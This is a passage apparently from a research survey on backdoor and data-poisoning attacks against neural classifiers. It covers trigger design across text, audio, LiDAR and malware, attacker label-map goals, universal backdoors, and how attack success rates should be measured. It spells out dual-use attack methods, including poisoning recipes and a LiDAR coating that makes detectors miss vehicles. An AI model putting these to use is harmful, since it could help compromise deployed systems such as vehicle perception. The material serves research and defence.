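The definition of a backdoor applies to other data with little change. The input x can be a film review, a recording or a set of sensor readings, and G(x) still adds the trigger to it, but the attacker can make different alterations to each type of data. Gao and colleagues list text, audio and wireless signals among the areas where researchers have extended backdoor attacks.

In text, a trigger can be a rare word, a complete sentence or a particular grammatical form. In *A Backdoor Attack Against LSTM-Based Text Classification Systems*, Dai and colleagues (2019) attacked a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They inserted a neutral sentence that could easily appear in a review and gave the altered reviews the target label. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time.

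A text trigger has to leave the text readable. An attacker can change a pixel from 100 to 101 without anyone noticing, but changing even one letter of a word produces a different word or a spelling mistake. A rare string of letters is easy for a network to learn and unlikely to occur by accident, but it looks odd to a reader and a spell-checker may flag it. A natural sentence looks harmless, but its individual words occur in many ordinary reviews. As in the bandana-and-badge problem, the attacker then needs the model to respond to the whole sentence and not just to a few of its words.

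Text triggers have a large advantage over physical objects because the attacker can usually make them identical every time, for example when submitting a review, with no camera to distort them. Processing can still remove a trigger, for example if the system reads only the first few hundred words and the trigger comes after them.

### Speech

A trigger for a speech classifier can be a short sound added to the recording. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a tone too high for people to hear as the trigger for networks that recognise spoken commands. Poisoning less than 1% of the training data gave the attack a 100% success rate. They also changed the answers of an Android app by playing the tone aloud near a phone, so the trigger still worked after passing through a loudspeaker and microphone.

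To capture an inaudible 21,000 Hz trigger, a recording system must take more than 42,000 samples per second, twice the tone's frequency. CD-quality audio, at 44,100, is just sufficient. Many speech systems use 16,000, which captures nothing above 8,000 Hz, so the trigger would be lost before it reached the network. An attacker could use a lower tone against such a system, but people might hear it.

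The timing of an audio trigger matters roughly as much as the position of a trigger in an image. A person may start speaking at any point in a recording, and an attacker playing a sound across a room can't line it up exactly with the words. A longer tone is easier to line up, and if nobody can hear it, the extra length doesn't make it more suspicious.

### Sensor readings and program files

LiDAR, a sensor used in many self-driving cars, sends out laser pulses and records their reflections as a cloud of points, each with a position and an intensity. It records how strongly a surface reflects the laser but not the surface's colour, so a coloured sticker may be useless as a trigger.

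Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, therefore start with the material. Their attacker can alter a small part of a public dataset and doesn't know the victim's model, but does know the laser's wavelength, which is 905 nanometres in most LiDAR units made for cars. They give each candidate material M a score:

score(M) = 0.2 × R_specular(M) + 0.8 × R_diffuse(M)

Specular (mirror-like) reflection is strong when the laser hits the surface head-on, but at other angles most of the light misses the sensor. Diffuse reflection scatters light in many directions, so some of it returns to the sensor from almost any angle. The attacker wants a trigger that works from many angles, so diffuse reflection gets the larger weight. Titanium dioxide scored highest of the materials compared, which included aluminium, copper, plastic and paper. It is cheap, and an attacker can apply it as a coating.

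The attacker has to simulate this coating in the training data. The usual formula for reflection from a rough surface uses the angles of the incoming and outgoing light, which aren't available, so Chaturvedi and colleagues replace the angle-dependent terms with their averages over all directions. They also adjust the trigger for distance, because a faraway object returns fewer points.

The goal is to make the detector miss a vehicle or draw too small a box around it. The attack succeeded 93.5% of the time in tests that included LiDAR and camera data collected outdoors. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that this is over 41% better than earlier physical attacks. Those attacks used either large objects, such as a ball on the roof of a car, or small ones that returned too few points to be reliable.

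The evidence is weaker for industrial sensors. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked a model that detects faults in a simulated power grid. Their trigger makes small changes to the readings so that the model reports a fault as normal operation. The altered readings have to be physically plausible, since voltages in a grid must be consistent with each other and with the equipment. The backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 84%, compared with 87% for a clean model. It performed badly on triggered readings, but Jean and Kuniyilh didn't run the clean model on the same readings, so some of the errors could come from the altered data rather than the backdoor.

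When the target is a malware classifier, the file must still run after the attacker adds the trigger. Overwriting part of a program at random will probably break it. It is safer to add data that the program never uses, or to change a label inside the file that doesn't affect what the program does. The trigger can be more conspicuous than one in an image, because few people read program files byte by byte.

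### What has no counterpart outside images

Some of the terms used for image triggers carry over to other data, but others don't.

| Image concept | Text | Speech | LiDAR | Program file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Inserted word or sentence | Short added sound | Coated area or added object | Added unused data |
| Position | Place in the text | Time in the recording | Place on the vehicle | Place in the file |
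| Size | Number of words | Length of the sound | Area and number of points | Number of bytes |
| Blend ratio | None | Volume of the added sound | No direct equivalent | None |

Blending is the clearest example of a method that suits images but not text or programs. An attacker can mix 80% of one photograph with 20% of another and get a valid image, but no word is 80% "excellent" and 20% "table", and averaging the bytes of two programs would almost certainly produce a file that doesn't run. Text models convert words into numbers that can be averaged, but an attacker who can only submit text can't send the model an average.

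Blending suits sound even better than images, because sounds from two sources add together in the air. An attacker can blend a trigger into someone's speech just by playing it nearby, but they would need something like a projector or a pane of glass to blend a faint picture into everything a camera sees.

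## Which inputs does the attacker redirect, and to which labels?

After choosing a trigger, the attacker must decide which true classes the trigger should affect and which label each class should receive. The label map S(y) represents both decisions, with S(y) = y for any class the trigger should not affect.

The table shows the common goals for a classifier with four classes: cat, dog, lorry and ship. Each cell gives the label the attacker wants for a triggered image, or "any" if the attacker doesn't care.

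| Goal | Triggered cat | Triggered dog | Triggered lorry | Triggered ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Ship | Any | Any | Any |
| Source-specific | Ship | Ship | Lorry | Ship |
| All-to-one | Ship | Ship | Ship | Ship |
| Many-to-many | Lorry | Lorry | Cat | Cat |
| All-to-all | Dog | Lorry | Ship | Cat |

A one-to-one attack sends one source class to one target label. A source-specific attack may have several source classes, such as cats and dogs, but the trigger must not affect the other classes. An all-to-one attack sends every class y to the same target t, so S(y) = t. A many-to-many attack has several source classes and several targets. All-to-all is the many-to-many case in which every class gets a new label, usually the next one on the list. With the K classes numbered from 0 to K − 1, this next-label rule is S(y) = (y + 1) mod K, where "mod K" sends the last class back to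 0.

Researchers use these names differently. Li and colleagues call an attack all-to-all whenever different triggered images have different target labels. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses "All-to-X" for an attack with X targets, so all-to-one is the case X = 1. (This is not the team that developed BppAttack.) Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, point out that the name "all-to-all" overstates what the attacker can do, because the attacker can get a cat classified as a dog but not as a lorry or a ship.

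### What the network has to learn

For an all-to-one backdoor, the network only has to detect the trigger and raise the target label's score, whatever else the image contains.

That shortcut can't produce an all-to-all backdoor. Suppose the trigger added a fixed amount to each class's score, written t_cat, t_dog and so on. On a clean photograph of a cat, the cat score exceeds the dog score by some positive amount a. To change the answer to "dog", the trigger has to close that gap. The same goes for the other three classes, with gaps b, c and d:

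t_dog − t_cat > a

t_lorry − t_dog > b

t_ship − t_lorry > c

t_cat − t_ship > d

Adding the four lines gives 0 on the left and a positive number on the right, so no fixed amounts can satisfy all of them. The trigger's effect must therefore depend on what else is in the image, and the network has to recognise both the trigger and the true class. The same argument rules out a fixed shift for any map that contains a loop, such as one that swaps cats and dogs.

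Wang and colleagues saw this difference during training. On CIFAR-10, the loss on poisoned samples dropped quickly only when the attack had a single target label. With ten target labels, poisoned samples had a higher loss than clean ones. The evidence that networks learn backdoors early therefore applies mainly to all-to-one attacks.

The need to recognise the true class also affects the choice of trigger. With five targets, patches succeeded about 90% of the time, while whole-image patterns stayed below 80% at the same poisoning rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that a whole-image pattern obscures the features the network needs to identify the class, whereas a patch leaves most of them intact.

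A source-specific backdoor should respond to the trigger only in images from the chosen source classes, so the network must also learn to ignore the trigger in other images. If the attacker adds only triggered cats labelled "ship", the network can fit them by classifying any triggered image as a ship, and nothing in the training data penalises this. To prevent it, the attacker can add triggered dogs and lorries with their correct labels. WaNet's "noise mode" similarly uses correctly labelled images with random warps to teach the network to respond only to the attacker's specific warp.

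To show that a backdoor is source-specific, researchers need to measure how often the trigger redirects inputs from the source classes and how often triggered inputs from other classes keep their correct labels. If a trigger makes the network label 95% of cats and 90% of lorries as ships, the backdoor is close to all-to-one, even if the attacker meant to redirect only cats. For their stop-sign attack, Gu and colleagues report the sticker's effect on stop signs but not on warning signs, so we can't tell which kind of backdoor the network learned.

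A narrower goal can be easier to achieve. The hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues worked better with one chosen source class than with every class as a source, but the attacker didn't need the trigger to fail on the other classes.

### Does success fall as the number of targets grows?

Wang and colleagues compared goals under one protocol. They trained the same network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a white 3 × 3 square as the trigger, and changed only the label map and the poisoning rate. They ran each setting five times. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, or 100 images, the average attack success rate was:

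| Number of target labels | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (all-to-one) | 87.8% |
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 (all-to-all) | 43.8% |

Some of this drop may come from having fewer examples of each rule. All 100 images in the all-to-one attack train the network to give the same answer, while the all-to-all attack has only about ten images for each class.

Poisoning more data closes much of the gap. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack succeeded 81.7% of the time with two targets and 75.9% with ten. An all-to-all attack still can't succeed much more often than the network recognises the true class, which helps explain the attack's high success rate on handwritten digits.

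The choice of labels matters as well as their number. Wang and colleagues used the usual shift for ten targets and random assignments for smaller numbers, then looked for better maps:

1. Train a surrogate network and average its internal features over the images of each class.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to put similar classes into X groups.
3. Give each group a different target label, choosing the assignment that puts the targets as far as possible from their groups in the surrogate's feature space.

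One mapping for CIFAR-10 uses two target labels. The network labels triggered images of cats, dogs and frogs as trucks, and triggered images from the other seven classes as dogs. It can separate the two groups by broad similarities among their classes, so it doesn't have to learn an arbitrary division.

With five targets and 0.2% poisoning, this raised success from 50.7% to 73.0%. On CIFAR-100, the average gain across poisoning rates was 25.8 percentage points with 10 targets but only 5.7 with 100, where every class needs its own target and grouping can't help. In a test with 20 targets, choosing the groups at random reduced success by 23.8 points, while choosing the target labels at random reduced it by only 0.8, so the grouping accounted for most of the improvement.

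In exchange, the attacker gives up some choice over the labels. An attacker who needs stop signs classified as speed-limit signs can't let an algorithm choose a different target. Wang and colleagues suggest fixing the important assignments first and letting the algorithm choose the rest, but leave a full study to later work.

### Several triggers

With one trigger and a fixed label map, the attacker can redirect each input to at most one wrong label. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua et al., 2022) gives an example in which the attacker needs more than one. An intruder wants to enter several managers' offices, and a face-recognition system opens each office only to its manager. The intruder therefore needs the system to identify the same face as several different people.

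The attacker can solve this by using a different trigger for each target. The label map then depends on the trigger k as well as the true class y. In the simplest case, S(y, k) = k, so trigger 1 makes the network output manager 1 regardless of who is at the door. The network must distinguish between the triggers, but it still doesn't need to use the face.

Xue and colleagues introduced two attacks in 2020, One-to-N and N-to-One. In One-to-N, the attacker changes the pixels in a small corner square by different amounts, and each amount corresponds to a different target label. For example, a slightly brighter square might make the network output "cat" and a much brighter one "dog". N-to-One has one target and several triggers, and the backdoor activates only when all the triggers are present. This reduces accidental activations, but the network has to learn not to respond to an incomplete set.

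Encoding the target in brightness limits the number of targets, because neighbouring levels become hard to distinguish. Doan and colleagues put the limit at four. Hou and colleagues rebuilt One-to-N with four targets and measured success rates of 99.6% on MNIST, 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on German traffic signs. They didn't have the original code, so the lower figures may partly reflect differences in their version. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) criticises the original trigger as obvious and develops less visible versions, including one with several triggers and several targets.

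In the M-to-N attack by Hou and colleagues, the attacker chooses M photographs from each of N target classes and converts them to greyscale to use as triggers. A trained network then hides one trigger in each image to be poisoned. Any one of a target class's M triggers is enough to make the classifier predict that class, whereas the N-to-One attack requires all of its triggers together. With five target classes and ten triggers for each, the success rate was between 95.5% and 99.9% on digits, small photographs and traffic signs.

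An attacker can also plant different kinds of trigger in the same training set. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) reports that several triggers largely coexisted on CIFAR-10, with high success rates, at a 10% poisoning rate under both all-to-one and all-to-all goals. At 0.2%, some triggers worked much better than others.

### Marksman: choosing the target at test time

An attacker may not know in advance which label will be useful. Marksman, the attack by Doan and colleagues, lets the attacker choose any class when using the model. A generator network takes an image x and the chosen label c and produces a faint pattern g(c, x). The triggered image is

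T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), with no value in g(c, x) larger than ε

The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. The classifier sees clean images with their correct labels and triggered images with randomly chosen wrong labels, and its loss is

ℓ( f(x), y ) + α ℓ( f(T(c, x)), c )

An α of about 0.8 worked best. The generator learns to make patterns that lead the classifier to the chosen label. Training both networks at the same time can slow the progress of each, so the attacker updates the generator only about once per pass through the data. The pattern for a target label varies with the image, and the attacker needs the generator to make it.

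Doan and colleagues compared Marksman with a simpler attack that gives each target label its own patch. They tried every wrong label as the target for every test image. The table shows the attack success rates and, for the patches at 50% poisoning, the drop in clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Patches, 10% poisoned | Patches, 50% poisoned | Drop in clean accuracy at 50% (points) | Marksman, 10% poisoned |
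|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.8% | 99.6% | 2.2 | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 99.0% | 5.8 | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | 37.6% | 99.3% | 5.1 | 99.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.3% | 95.1% | 5.2 | 99.9% |

Marksman reduced clean accuracy by at most 1 percentage point at 10% poisoning. The attack normally requires full control of training, but an attacker can train the generator in advance and use it to poison data for someone else's network. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded at least 99.1% of the time, even when that network had a different architecture from the one used to train the generator. Doan and colleagues suspect that the generator learns something close to adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks. If so, some of the attack's success may not depend on the backdoor.

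### Universal backdoors: thousands of targets

An attacker who can alter only a few images in a very large dataset can't realistically poison 10% of it. Such an attacker also can't easily build a separate backdoor for every class, because poisoning 120 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 120,000 images, roughly a tenth of the training set.

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, reduce this to two images per class by giving similar classes similar triggers:

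1. Pass 25 images from each class through a public, already trained network and record its internal features.
2. Compress the features to 30 numbers that separate the classes well.
3. Average each number over each class, then compare it with the average over all classes. Write 1 if the class's value is higher and 0 if it isn't. This gives each class a 30-bit code.
4. Draw the code as a grid of black and white squares, each 8 × 8 pixels, in the top-left corner of the image. The grid covers 3.8% of the image.
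5. Add the grid for each target to a few randomly chosen images and give them that target's label.

To use the backdoor, the attacker stamps the code for the desired class on any image.

Because the classes share a code, a poisoned image for one class also helps the network learn the triggers for others. With two poisoned images for each of 1,000 classes, each complete code appears in only two images, but all 2,000 images contain a value for every bit. If a bit is 1 for half the classes, 1,000 images show it as 1 and 1,000 show it as 0. The codes for two similar dog breeds may differ in only a few bits, so most of what the network learns from one also applies to the other.

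As a baseline, Schneider and colleagues gave each class a random coloured grid in the same place. The last two columns show the attack success rate, averaged over all target classes.

| Classes | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per class | Shared codes | Random grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.16% | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.39% | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
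| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.62% | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 12,000 | 0.40% | 6 | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 0.22% | 3 | 91.8% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | 0.15% | 2 | 47.3% | 0.02% |

The codes help most when poisoned images are scarce. At eight images per class, random grids did slightly better, because 30 bits weren't enough to give all 1,000 classes clearly different codes. The attacker can't freely assign the more than one billion possible 30-bit codes, since each class's code comes from that class's features.

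Schneider and colleagues describe their attack as controlling models with up to 6,000 classes while poisoning only 0.15% of the data. With 6,000 classes, though, it succeeded only 47.3% of the time, down from 99.7% with fewer classes. The larger number of classes may not itself have caused the drop, because the number of poisoned images stayed at 12,000, so each class received fewer of them.

The random grids also cast doubt on the weak patch results in the Marksman study. The grids achieved perfect success on ImageNet with eight poisoned images per class, while Marksman's patches reached only 48.7% on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, or about 500 images per class. The networks, datasets and patches all differed, so neither figure reliably shows how well separate patches work in general. The ImageNet network also learned the random grids only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had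 begun to overfit, so stopping training earlier could have prevented the backdoor.

The black-and-white grid is easy to see. Blending the code over the whole image made it less conspicuous, but the attack then succeeded 0.4% of the time with 2,000 poisoned images and 92.9% with 8,000. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to turn the class codes into faint patterns. The network treats the classes as points on a graph and connects those with similar codes, so that related classes get related triggers. The loss penalises patterns that are too visible and rewards those that make an existing clean classifier output the target class.

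Lin and colleagues report success rates of up to 91.3% on ImageNet, with poisoning rates as low as 0.16%. But because they train the patterns to fool a clean classifier, the patterns may work partly as universal adversarial perturbations. The poisoning's contribution is the reported success rate minus the patterns' success rate on an unpoisoned copy of the victim's network.

### When any wrong label will do

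In the untargeted version of BadNets, Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on traffic signs of all three classes and gave each altered image a random incorrect label. The resulting network correctly classified 1.3% of signs with the square (0.8% of stop signs, 0.8% of speed-limit signs and 1.9% of warning signs). Its accuracy on clean signs was 86.4%, 3.6 percentage points below the honestly trained network's.

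The 1.3% accuracy is far below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. To be wrong this often, the network must still identify the true class and give it a low probability. The random labels train it to do this. A triggered stop sign has the label "speed limit" about half the time and "warning" the other half, but never "stop". Nothing in the image indicates which wrong label it has, so the network minimises its loss by giving each a probability of about 50% and "stop" almost none.

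If the random labels could include the correct one, the network could minimize its loss by giving all three classes equal probability, and about a third of its answers would still be right. For an untargeted attack, the attacker must therefore use only wrong labels or accept some correct answers.

There is no target label to count, so researchers measure how far accuracy on triggered inputs falls below a clean model's.

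### Goals for detectors and encoders

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label, so a label map describes only some of the changes an attacker might want. Gu and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign detector but changed only the labels. In other attacks described earlier, the trigger makes the detector label every object as a person, miss a vehicle or draw a box that is too small. Researchers need a separate success measure for each goal, such as the share of vehicles the detector misses.

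A pretrained encoder E outputs a list of numbers instead of a label. The attacker can choose a reference image r, such as a photograph of a lorry, and train E so that E(G(x)), its output for the triggered version of any image x, is close to E(r). A classifier later built on E will then probably label triggered images as lorries, if it has a lorry class and classifies r as a lorry. The attacker can measure how similar the two outputs are before releasing E, but the attack success rate depends on the classifier built later.

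### Backdoors as marks of ownership

The owner of a dataset or model can use the same mechanism to check whether someone has copied it. A dataset owner adds some poisoned samples before releasing the dataset. If a company's model later responds to the secret trigger, the company probably trained on that dataset. A model owner can plant a backdoor during training and test a suspected copy in the same way. Both tests need only the suspected model's outputs, not its weights.

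An ownership mark doesn't have to work as reliably as an attack. Suppose clean models give the owner's label to 10% of triggered images, and a suspect model gives it to 15 out of 50. If the images are independent, the chance of a clean model reaching at least 15 is below 1 in 10,000. A 30% success rate would be poor for an attack, but here it is strong evidence that the model learned the mark. The owner must measure the 10% on clean models of the same kind, because a pattern that produces the owner's label in every network is not evidence of copying.

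Hou and colleagues note that untargeted backdoors are useful for protecting the copyright of datasets. One advantage is that someone who discovers the trigger can cause errors but can't choose the label. The backdoor still makes every model trained on the data vulnerable, including models trained by people with permission to use it.

### The goals compared

In the table, A is the set of source classes, t is a fixed target, and k is the target assigned to the trigger in use.

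| Goal | Label map | What the network must learn | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | S(y) = t for one source class; no requirement for the others | The trigger; it may ignore the true class | Triggered source inputs receive t |
| Source-specific | S(y) = t if y is in A, otherwise S(y) = y | The trigger, and whether the true class is in A | Triggered inputs from A receive t, and the others keep their correct labels |
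| All-to-one | S(y) = t | The trigger | Triggered inputs receive t |
| All-to-all | S(y) = (y + 1) mod K | The trigger and the true class | Each triggered input receives the label after its own |
| Many-to-many, one trigger | A chosen target for each group of source classes | The trigger and the group the true class belongs to | Each triggered input receives its group's target |
| One-to-N, Marksman and universal | S(y, k) = k | Which target the trigger encodes | The input receives the target chosen at test time |
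| N-to-One | S(y) = t if all N triggers are present, otherwise y | The complete set of triggers | Inputs with the full set receive t, and those with an incomplete set don't |
| Untargeted | Any label except y | The trigger and, for near-total failure, the true class | Accuracy on triggered inputs falls well below a clean model's |
| Ownership mark | Any of the above | The same as for the chosen map | The suspect model responds to the trigger more often than clean models do by chance |

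## How are attack success and clean accuracy measured?

Clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) are simple to calculate, but both depend on which inputs the researcher counts, and both are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison.

### The formulas

Let f be the backdoored model. Let E be the test inputs that the attacker wants to redirect, meaning those whose intended label S(y) differs from their true label y. Then:

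Clean accuracy = (number of test inputs with f(x) = y) / (number of test inputs)

ASR = (number of inputs in E with f(G(x)) = S(y)) / (number of inputs in E)

Robust accuracy = (number of inputs in E with f(G(x)) = y) / (number of inputs in E)

Accuracy drop = (clean accuracy of a clean model) − (clean accuracy of f)

The clean model in the last formula must have the same architecture, clean data and training settings as the backdoored one. Wu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on Tiny ImageNet without a backdoor, and their accuracy ranged from 44.9% to 77.0%, so comparing two different kinds of network would not measure the effect of a backdoor.

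*SoK* compared the average accuracy of its clean and poisoned models and found a drop of less than 1% in almost all cases. Drops this small are hard to measure with one model of each kind. On 10,000 test images, a drop of 0.2 percentage points is 20 fewer correct predictions, which could easily come from random variation in training.

### Why robust accuracy isn't 100% minus ASR

A triggered input can receive the attacker's label, its true label or some other wrong label. Suppose an attacker wants triggered images of cats classified as ships. Of 1,000 such images, the model labels 700 as ships, 100 as cats and 200 as dogs. The attack success rate (ASR) is 70%, and the robust accuracy, the share of triggered images given their true label, is 10%. Subtracting the ASR from 100% would overstate robust accuracy as 30%, because it would count the 200 images labeled as dogs as correct.

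A defence can stop a backdoor's trigger from producing the target label without restoring the correct one. In tests of many attacks and defences, Wu and colleagues found that the share of triggered inputs given some other wrong label was lowest on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and rose through GTSRB (43) and CIFAR-100 (100) to Tiny ImageNet (200). They suggest that more classes make it harder to recover the correct label.

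Ordinary mistakes must explain part of this, because one of the clean networks was only 57.8% accurate on Tiny ImageNet, so even a perfect repair would leave about 42% of answers wrong. But they can't explain the whole order of the datasets, since the same kind of network was more accurate on GTSRB (98.1%) than on CIFAR-10 (93.7%).

Wu and colleagues also use a score that combines the two main measurements. If ΔASR and ΔCA are the falls in ASR and clean accuracy after a defence, written as fractions, the defence effectiveness rate is

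DER = ( max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔCA) + 1 ) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, but a useless one can score higher. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model has 94% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100% with the target label "ship", and a defence makes it predict "cat" for every image. The ASR falls to 0% and clean accuracy falls to 10%, so the score is (1 − 0.84 + 1) / 2 = 0.58. Wu and colleagues' second score, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy, gives this defence about 0.14.

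### One target label: leave out its own images

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 in each class. In an all-to-one attack with the target label "ship", the researcher should add the trigger to the other 9,000 images and leave out the ships, because a ship labelled "ship" is a correct answer and not a successful attack. Turner and colleagues build this rule into their formula:

ASR = Pr[ f(G(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

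where t is the target label. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) follows the same rule and tests its multi-source attacks on those 9,000 images.

Keeping the ships in the count inflates the ASR. A model that ignores the trigger and is 94.7% accurate in every class would label 947 of the 1,000 ships as ships, and these alone would give an apparent ASR of about 9.5%. The model would also misclassify 477 of the other 9,000 images. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, 53 of the images would be labeled "ship", raising the apparent ASR to 10.0%. With the ships left out, the ASR would be 53 / 9,000, or 0.6%.

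The same error makes a working attack look stronger. With K classes of equal size, and a model that still labels every triggered target-class image correctly,

apparent ASR = ASR + (1 − ASR) / K

On CIFAR-10, a true ASR of 40% would be measured as 46%, and 99% as 99.1%. With 200 classes the error is at most half a percentage point, but with two classes an ASR of 40% would be measured as 70%. The mistake therefore matters most for weak attacks on datasets with few classes.

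Published definitions often omit this rule. Li and colleagues define the ASR as the share of triggered test samples that the model assigns to the target label, and their formula for the attacker's error averages over all inputs, including those that already have the target label. A reader may have to check the code to find out which images a paper counted.

### Many target labels: the ceiling

In an all-to-all attack every class gets a new label, so all 10,000 images count towards the ASR. But the network has to recognise the class as well as the trigger. Let h(x) be the class it recognises in a triggered image x. If the network always detects the trigger and follows the next-label rule, it outputs h(x) + 1, which equals the intended label, y + 1, only when h(x) = y. The ASR therefore equals the network's accuracy at recognising the objects in triggered images, which will be close to its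 clean accuracy if the trigger hides little of the object.

For example, suppose the label after "cat" is "dog" and the label after "dog" is "lorry". If the network mistakes a triggered cat for a dog, it outputs "lorry". This counts as a failed attack, even though the trigger worked as the attacker planned.

*Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists results for both goals. The LIRA attack trains a faint trigger and the model together.

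| Attack and dataset | Clean accuracy, all-to-all | ASR, all-to-all | ASR, all-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack, GTSRB | 99.5% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| BppAttack, CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 94.3% | 99.9% |
| BppAttack, CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 73.7% | 100% |
| LIRA, Tiny ImageNet | 58% | 59% | 100% |

LIRA's 59% all-to-all ASR on Tiny ImageNet may be close to the maximum for a network that is only 58% accurate. In an all-to-one attack, 59% would mean that the trigger failed on 41% of the images. All-to-all and all-to-one ASR can't be compared directly, because they have different maximums and count different images.

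Dividing an all-to-all ASR by the clean accuracy gives a fairer idea of how well the backdoor works. Zhao and colleagues say that an all-to-all ASR of about 94% on CIFAR-10 leaves room for improvement, but they explain the 99% scores on GTSRB by the clean network's accuracy of about 99% there, and the same reasoning applies to CIFAR-10. For BppAttack on CIFAR-100, this ratio is 98%. The correction is rough because some triggers make the object harder to recognise.

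An all-to-all attack can score below the ceiling because the network hasn't fully learned the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues ran one with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded 43.8% of the time, far below the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

An attacker can also get past the ceiling by encoding the target label in the trigger. In *Impart*, the attacker looks up the image's true label, takes the next class as the target and uses a surrogate network to compute a faint pattern that resembles that class. The victim's network can then predict the target class from the pattern without recognising the object. On Tiny ImageNet, this attack reached an ASR of 74.1% with a clean accuracy of 59.3%. Part of the improvement that Zhao and colleagues report over earlier all-to-all attacks comes from information that those attacks didn't give the network.

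### Would a clean model give the same answers?

To rule out the possibility that the trigger pattern also fools networks without a backdoor, the researcher should run the same triggered images through a clean model and count how many it classifies as the attacker's label.

Zhao and colleagues report this control, which matters for their attack because they compute its patterns in much the same way as adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, clean models gave the attacker's label to 14.3% of the images in the all-to-all test and 17.4% in the all-to-one test. Random mistakes would account for less than 1%, so the patterns fool clean models to some extent. The backdoored models gave the attacker's label to more than 96% of the images in both tests, so most of the attack's success is due to the backdoor.

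Another control is to give the backdoored model the wrong trigger. Chen and colleagues measured how often a wrong trigger produced the target label, and aimed for 0%. They dropped their usual 85% confidence requirement here, which makes the test stricter. For triggers made separately for each image, Nguyen and Tran ran the equivalent test by putting one image's trigger on another.

### How much does the result depend on the run?

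Two networks trained on the same poisoned data can learn the backdoor to different degrees, because training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. The attacker's choice of which images to poison adds more variation.

*Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) reports the spread of its results on CIFAR-100. With 297 poisoned images and a sample-specific trigger, random selection gave an ASR of 18.7% ± 3.3, and the paper's own selection method gave 21.5% ± 1.8. The difference is smaller than the spread for random selection, so either method could have come out ahead if each had been run only once. The difference was much more convincing with a different trigger and 198 poisoned images, where random selection gave 68.6% ± 1.8 and the paper's method gave 84.8% ± 3.2.

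This variation comes mostly from training, so the researcher has to train more models rather than test more images. With 9,900 triggered test images, the sampling error for an ASR of 19% is only about 0.4 percentage points.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) averages its figures over ten attacked models and ten clean ones for each setting. Averages should come with a measure of spread. Nine models with an ASR of 99% and one with 9% average 90%, the same as ten models with 90% each, but in the first case the attacker has a one in ten chance of getting almost no backdoor.

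The target class also affects the results. When Liu and colleagues tried their reflection attack with five target classes on GTSRB, the ASR ranged from 88.0% to 91.8% and clean accuracy from 81.3% to 86.3%. They give one result per class, so some of this variation may be due to chance. Other attacks depend far more on the target class. When Turner and colleagues tested a plain patch with correct labels, its ASR exceeded 50% for only one of ten classes, so reporting that class alone would have been very misleading.

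Researchers should also report clean accuracy for each class, since the average can hide a large loss in one of them, as it did for the speed-limit signs in the BadNets study. *T-Backdoor* (2026) attacks networks that process brief pulses over time, using a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with a camera that registers changes in brightness. For one trigger, clean accuracy was 67.1% overall but 49.7% on the three source classes. If all ten classes were the same size, the other seven averaged about 75%. Readers would need a clean model's accuracy on each class to tell how much of this gap the backdoor caused, since the source classes may be harder to classify.

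A confusion matrix, one of the analysis tools in BackdoorBench, shows such problems. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted label, so it also shows which wrong labels the classifier predicts for each class.

The trigger should have the same strength in training and at test time, or the researcher should report both strengths. Wu and colleagues found, as Chen and colleagues did, that a stronger test trigger generally raises the ASR. If one attack strengthens its trigger at test time and another doesn't, the difference in ASR may be due more to the strengthening than to the trigger's design. It is fairest to report each attack's ASR at its training strength first, then with the stronger trigger. Wu and colleagues also moved patches between corners. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a patch in one top corner also responded to a patch in the other top corner, but not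 to one at the bottom. They did not see this pattern on CIFAR-100.

### Source-specific attacks need another number

For a source-specific attack, researchers should report the ASR together with the false-activation rate:

False-activation rate = (number of triggered inputs from other classes that receive the target label) / (number of triggered inputs from other classes)

*CASSOCK* (2022) tests each model on 2,000 triggered images from the source class, 2,000 triggered images from classes that are neither source nor target, and 4,000 clean images. It repeats the baseline attack six times with different source and target classes.

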